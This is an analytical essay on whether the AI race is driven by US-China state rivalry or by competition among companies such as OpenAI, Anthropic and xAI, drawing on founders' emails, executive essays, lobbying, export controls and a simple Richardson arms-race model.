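Economists' models of AI races mostly leave governments out, but American officials describe the race mainly as one between countries. On 8 September 2026 the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the United States couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank. If he is right, ending the rivalry between the two governments would remove the main reason to move fast. Much less would change if the companies are mostly racing one another or trying to win customers.

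### Companies started to counter other companies

The founders of OpenAI wanted a counterweight to Google. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that people almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". The name came from a wartime government programme, but the rival was Google, and the email doesn't mention China. A month later Altman sent Musk a plan for the laboratory, and Musk agreed to it. Early in 2016, soon after OpenAI's launch, Musk wrote that Google's DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".

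These emails became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. They are unusually good evidence of motive because the two men wrote them privately, before they had a product to promote or a law to oppose.

Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, aiming, according to the Miami Herald, to be more responsible than its competitors. Amodei's plan for a "race to the top" on safety depends on having competitors to influence. In his essay of 30 November 2026, he concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". In *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, Murgia (2026) blames the split between OpenAI and Anthropic for a race-like dynamic towards ever more powerful models.

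Musk set up xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause. In April he told an interviewer that OpenAI was training its chatbot to be politically correct and that Google's co-founder Larry Page did not take the dangers of AI seriously enough. He said he would therefore build a "maximum truth-seeking AI" of his own.

People who distrusted whoever was ahead started all three companies, and each company added another competitor to the race without needing a foreign enemy as a reason. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026), a critic of the industry, describes a similar race today among a handful of barely regulated companies trying "to win market share and attract investor cash". The 2024 price war among Chinese companies also supports the view that the race doesn't depend on rivalry between states, since those companies all answered to the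 same government.

A founder's motive explains why a company entered the race, but only partly explains why it is still competing ten years later. OpenAI's founders had in mind a nonprofit laboratory with perhaps a few dozen leading researchers. Today's data centres need power stations, building permits and imported chips, all of which governments can block.

### The case that governments are essential

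Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case that rivalry between states matters in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicted that by about 2030 a single group of data centres for training AI could cost more than $1 trillion and use over 20% of the electricity the United States then produced. He thought companies couldn't build that much without faster permits and new power plants, or keep their secrets from Chinese spies without government help. He expected the government to take over much of the work before the end of the decade. He argued that "the free world's very survival" was at stake because superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage.

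The Trump administration adopted much of this reasoning. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by declaring that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The plan promises less regulation, quicker permits for data centres and power lines, and better enforcement of chip controls. A month earlier, Beall (2025) had urged a House committee to seek dominance through "deregulation and acceleration", while warning that superintelligence without guardrails could destroy electrical grids. Republicans and Democrats on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party insisted that America must lead, according to Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race*. Feith (2026) told a Senate committee in June that the administration "rightly recognizes that America must win the AI race with China".

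Pethokoukis (2026), in *Yes, deep concern about China should influence AI policy in Washington*, asks readers to imagine that a Chinese company had released the first ChatGPT in late 2022. Washington might have immediately spent heavily on AI, and few people would have supported a proposed pause.

In Richardson's terms, a friendly government lowers the drag on spending for every company in the country. A hostile one could raise it so far that neither money nor rivalry would keep spending up. The government matters more than an ordinary cause of the race because it controls things that companies can't buy from anyone else.

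The history fits this view less well. OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Google reacted to it, before either had received much special help from Washington. Aschenbrenner himself expected companies to pay for most of the buildup out of their AI revenue. And the government has not always put the race with China first. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China its H200, a more powerful chip than the controls had allowed. FDD (2026), House testimony from a think tank that favours a hard line on China, called the decision damaging to the president's own goal of winning. Supporters answered that the sales would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology.

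### Money and a sense of mission

Companies might keep investing even if they had no rivals at home and their government had none abroad. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that AI is such a glittering prize that civilisation would struggle to restrain it at all. Quartz reports that he described the trillions of dollars at stake as a "trap". Anthropic reportedly planned to tell investors that it could compete for more than $30 trillion of revenue, a figure Karpf also cites. A monopolist would also want that revenue and could charge higher prices.

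Some of the people running these companies also believe that more people will die if AI is delayed. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He trained as a biologist and began working on AI in 2014 because he thought it would speed up medical research. OpenAI calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", citing scientific discovery and treatments for disease as well as national security. These statements serve the companies' interests, but Amodei's career before Anthropic supports his account.

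Google in the 2010s gives a rough idea of what a company does without a close competitor. It bought DeepMind in 2014, before OpenAI existed, and kept funding it despite losses, including a reported £477 million for 2019. Google had a chatbot by 2021 but saw no need to release it. Ambition and curiosity were enough to motivate years of research, but at a tiny fraction of today's spending and with no hurry.

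The comparison understates how strong internal drivers would be now. In 2019 hardly anyone was paying for language models, while in 2026 OpenAI had to turn subscribers away. If Google had that many customers and no rivals, it would build data centres quickly. It might still be slow to develop new models, because customers couldn't switch to another company.

### Is China's government racing?

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, finds little evidence that China's government was racing to build superintelligence, and he warns that Americans who believe in such a race may bring it about. Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission on China that Americans are fixated on having the most advanced model, and that it would be a mistake to assume the Chinese are too.

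Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy of "fast follow", in which China would work to catch up in chip production while concentrating on applications such as manufacturing, where it is already strong. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?*, a June 2026 discussion, also stresses how differently the two countries approach AI.

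China's government can care mostly about factories while Chinese companies race for the frontier. Liang Wenfeng has said that DeepSeek's goal is artificial general intelligence, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive said that his company was aiming beyond it, for superintelligence. Many American speeches about "China" don't distinguish the government from the companies. For example, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi said at the hearing covered by Fox Business that China was making "an all-out push to dominate AGI".

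Even if the critics are right about Beijing's aims, that doesn't explain American behaviour. McNamara's planners prepared for the worst plausible opponent, and a government that does the same will hurry whether or not its rival does. Beijing can make the same calculation. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, points out that an overwhelming American lead could make China think it was running out of time to act, and so provoke the conflict the lead was supposed to prevent. He also asks what a "lead" means when one country may have the best model and the other may have AI in more of its factories.

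### China as a reason not to slow down

The evidence may fit a narrower claim better than any of the broad ones, namely that rivalry between companies sets the pace, while fear of China is the reason people give for not restraining it. Amodei's September essay comes close to saying this. He blames "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" for making the risks of AI worse, but he cites China to explain why companies can't slow down as much as they like. Bauschard reports that Amodei argued democracies can slow down only as much as their lead allows, because otherwise projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would overtake them.

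Ortutay reports Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, but only a few months ahead of one another. Anthropic's six-week delay uses up about half of a typical lead over OpenAI or Google, but only an eighth to a quarter of a six-to-twelve-month lead over China. If all the American companies waited three months together, they would still be three to nine months ahead of the Chinese ones. Other American companies therefore limit how long one company can wait alone more than China does, though China limits how long they could all wait together.

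Even that limit may be looser than it looks, because Amodei's rule assumes that Chinese companies would keep going at full speed while American ones slowed. *America First*, an essay on Substack, argues that coordinated pacing in the United States would probably slow open models elsewhere too, though it relies on a rough outside estimate of where those models' progress comes from. If followers owe much of their progress to studying the leaders, they will have less to learn from when the leaders slow down. They could still use the time to catch up, and they would then no longer need a leader to learn from.

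Most safety rules would use up computing power rather than delay companies by months. OpenAI's monitoring, for instance, takes about a sixth of the capacity it is applied to. If American companies had five times as much computing power as Chinese ones and all gave up a sixth of it, they would still have more than four times as much.

Officials use China as a reason to reject limits. In September 2026 the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that a moratorium on AI development would make America lose its competitive edge over China, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites Reuters for his remarks. According to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026), Trump has aimed similar warnings at people who want to restrict data centres or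 slow AI down.

Companies have used the argument to ask for specific favours. In its March 2025 submission for the AI Action Plan, OpenAI asked for relief from state AI laws and the right to train on copyrighted material. It wrote that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers can use such data and American ones cannot. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has been the biggest donor to Leading the Future, a political fund that Fortune (2026) describes as lobbying for policies friendly to the industry. When the fund started in August 2025, it listed preventing Chinese superiority in AI among its aims.

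On 30 November 2026, however, the companies' statements were only partly about China. Amodei rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" and gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and it can be built safely. OpenAI wrote that countries have a growing stake in the most capable systems, but also that commercial competition "drives progress" and keeps power from concentrating. It still called for limits on superintelligence. Both companies asked for some restraint that day, so fear of China had not ruled it out entirely.

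Lawmakers haven't always found the argument convincing either. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, although the ban's supporters had warned about China. Anthropic then backed AI transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, according to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. State lawmakers are also introducing restrictions on data centres at a record pace because of electricity prices, water and noise. Pennsylvania now requires data centre developers who want state permits to make binding commitments on energy costs and the environment.

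The argument has worked better in Washington, where Congress has not passed a law limiting how fast companies train their models. It also works better against a pause than against a requirement to publish safety reports, which barely slows companies down. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that calls for restrictions were growing as the balance of power in Washington was about to shift. A serious vote on limits in the new Congress would show how much influence the argument still has.

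Fear of China can also be a reason to accept restraint. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) explains that Amodei wants to hold China back by other means, including three bills on chips and chipmaking, so that American companies have room to take precautions. Aschenbrenner had likewise valued a long lead partly because it would leave time for safety. In September, Amodei asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and to crack down on smuggling. China also objected to this version, and Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Beijing dismissed it in those terms.

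### Do the companies believe it?

Companies use the fear of losing to China to argue for very different policies. OpenAI used it to ask for access to copyrighted data, Anthropic uses it to ask for chip controls, and Nvidia has cited competition with China to argue that it should be allowed to sell chips there. Each request suits the company that makes it, so what a company gives up is better evidence of what it believes.

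In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies under Chinese control, wherever they were based, and an executive put the cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. That December Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Nvidia had agreed to invest in Anthropic weeks before, so Anthropic was lobbying against the wishes of an investor and supplier. But both positions also hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and the sales ban makes it harder for them to copy Claude.

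In July 2025 WIRED published a private memo in which Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from Gulf states, although this would probably enrich dictators. Without the money, he wrote, it would be "substantially harder to stay on the frontier". He still opposed building large data centres in the region, because he thought power would go to whoever controlled the chips. Amodei therefore seems to believe what he says about authoritarian governments, but he was willing to compromise when the alternative was to fall behind other companies.

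OpenAI's position has changed more often. In May 2023 Altman asked the Senate for an agency to license the most powerful models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". *Sam Altman renews his 'democratic AI' pitch* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 he was again presenting the race as one between democracies and authoritarians. By November OpenAI was proposing limits on superintelligence. Chinese companies became stronger throughout these years, so if fear of them had determined OpenAI's view of regulation, its support for limits should have weakened steadily. Changes of government in Washington and OpenAI's own accidents explain the timing better.

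Chinese state media go further and treat the whole debate as a pretence. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) claims that the companies want to preserve their dominance, and points out that they were still adding computing power and models while calling for restraint. The newspaper has an obvious interest in saying so and ignores the training that OpenAI stopped in August, but it is right that the spending plans didn't shrink.

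Internal messages about particular decisions would be the best evidence. In those that have leaked, executives worry about other companies. Altman worries about Google in his code red, Sergey Brin about Anthropic in his memo, and Mark Chen about Meta in his message about pay. DeepSeek also alarmed OpenAI and Meta, but as a competitor with a good, cheap model. This suggests that executives think about China less when they plan products than when they talk to officials. However, the leaked messages are a biased sample, because memos about products go to thousands of employees, while discussions of national security probably stay among a few. A board paper that compared launch dates with the expected progress of Chinese models would be much stronger evidence that fear of China affects decisions.

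### Without the rivalry

If the United States and China remained separate countries but neither saw the other's AI as a security threat, much of the private money would stay in AI. Investors bought Anthropic's shares because they expected profits, and customers would still want the product. Some state-backed money might go elsewhere, since governments invest in AI partly for influence. American investors could also back companies such as DeepSeek, because the United States would have no security reason to limit investment in Chinese AI as it does now.

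Competition for customers would probably become fiercer. Lohn notes that cheap Chinese models already undercut American AI services, and that even major American companies run them on their own servers. He adds that American companies withhold their services from China, and that China's internet controls also block those services. If both barriers were removed, OpenAI and Alibaba would sell to the same customers in both countries.

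Ending export controls would push in the same direction. Chinese developers could buy Nvidia's best chips, and at least one might reach the frontier. Chip supply can't grow quickly, so American companies would get a smaller share or pay more until factories caught up. They would build somewhat less than they do now, and the Chinese companies would build more. There would be more serious competitors, and in the simple contest model an extra competitor raises total spending.

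Government contracts matter least. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Together these are worth at most $800 million, about 0.1% of what the four biggest spenders plan to invest in 2026. Anthropic's annualised revenue also more than tripled between the end of 2025 and April 2026, despite a dispute with the Pentagon, which declared the company a threat to the supply chain after it refused to allow some military uses of Claude. Anthropic told a court that a ban on government use could cost it billions, partly because other customers might leave, and it won an order blocking the ban.

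The effect on regulation is the hardest to predict. Opponents of limits would lose their most effective argument, but they could still point to economic growth, medical benefits and the difficulty of writing good rules. Congress has failed for years to pass a general internet privacy law, for reasons that had little to do with China. Fear of China has even led to regulation, as when Congress voted in 2024 to force the sale of TikTok. An end to the rivalry would therefore make American limits on AI more likely, but not certain.

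Removing the rivalry between states would do more to help bring about a joint limit. The US and Chinese governments set up a dialogue on AI in the autumn of 2026 that covers exchanges about model testing and communication about serious incidents. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow development. Governments that didn't fear each other could go further, and a rule that covered both countries would answer the objection that the other side won't stop.

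Regulation, slower permits and scarcer chips all act as drag in Richardson's equations, and their effect depends on how strongly the companies react to one another. With two equal companies and a push of 1, each settles at 1/(drag − reaction):

| Reaction between companies | Effort with a drag of 1 | Effort with a drag of 1.1 | Fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0.91 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.67 | 17% |
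| 0.8 | 5 | 3.33 | 33% |

When companies react strongly to each other, a little extra drag slows them a lot, because each also slows in response to the other. Rivalry between states could therefore speed up the race a lot by keeping drag low, even if no executive ever thought about China. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show how competition between companies and rivalry between states may both contribute to the speed of the race.

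The race could certainly have started without rivalry between states, because the founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were all reacting to other companies. It would very probably continue without it too, since none of the changes above would leave the companies without customers or reasons to distrust one another.

The race's speed is much less certain, and could change in either direction. In the first year or two, better-equipped Chinese companies might intensify competition while the law stayed the same. Over a longer period, the two governments would have a better chance of agreeing on limits, which could make the race slower than it is now. If they never agreed, the end of their rivalry might leave the companies racing faster.
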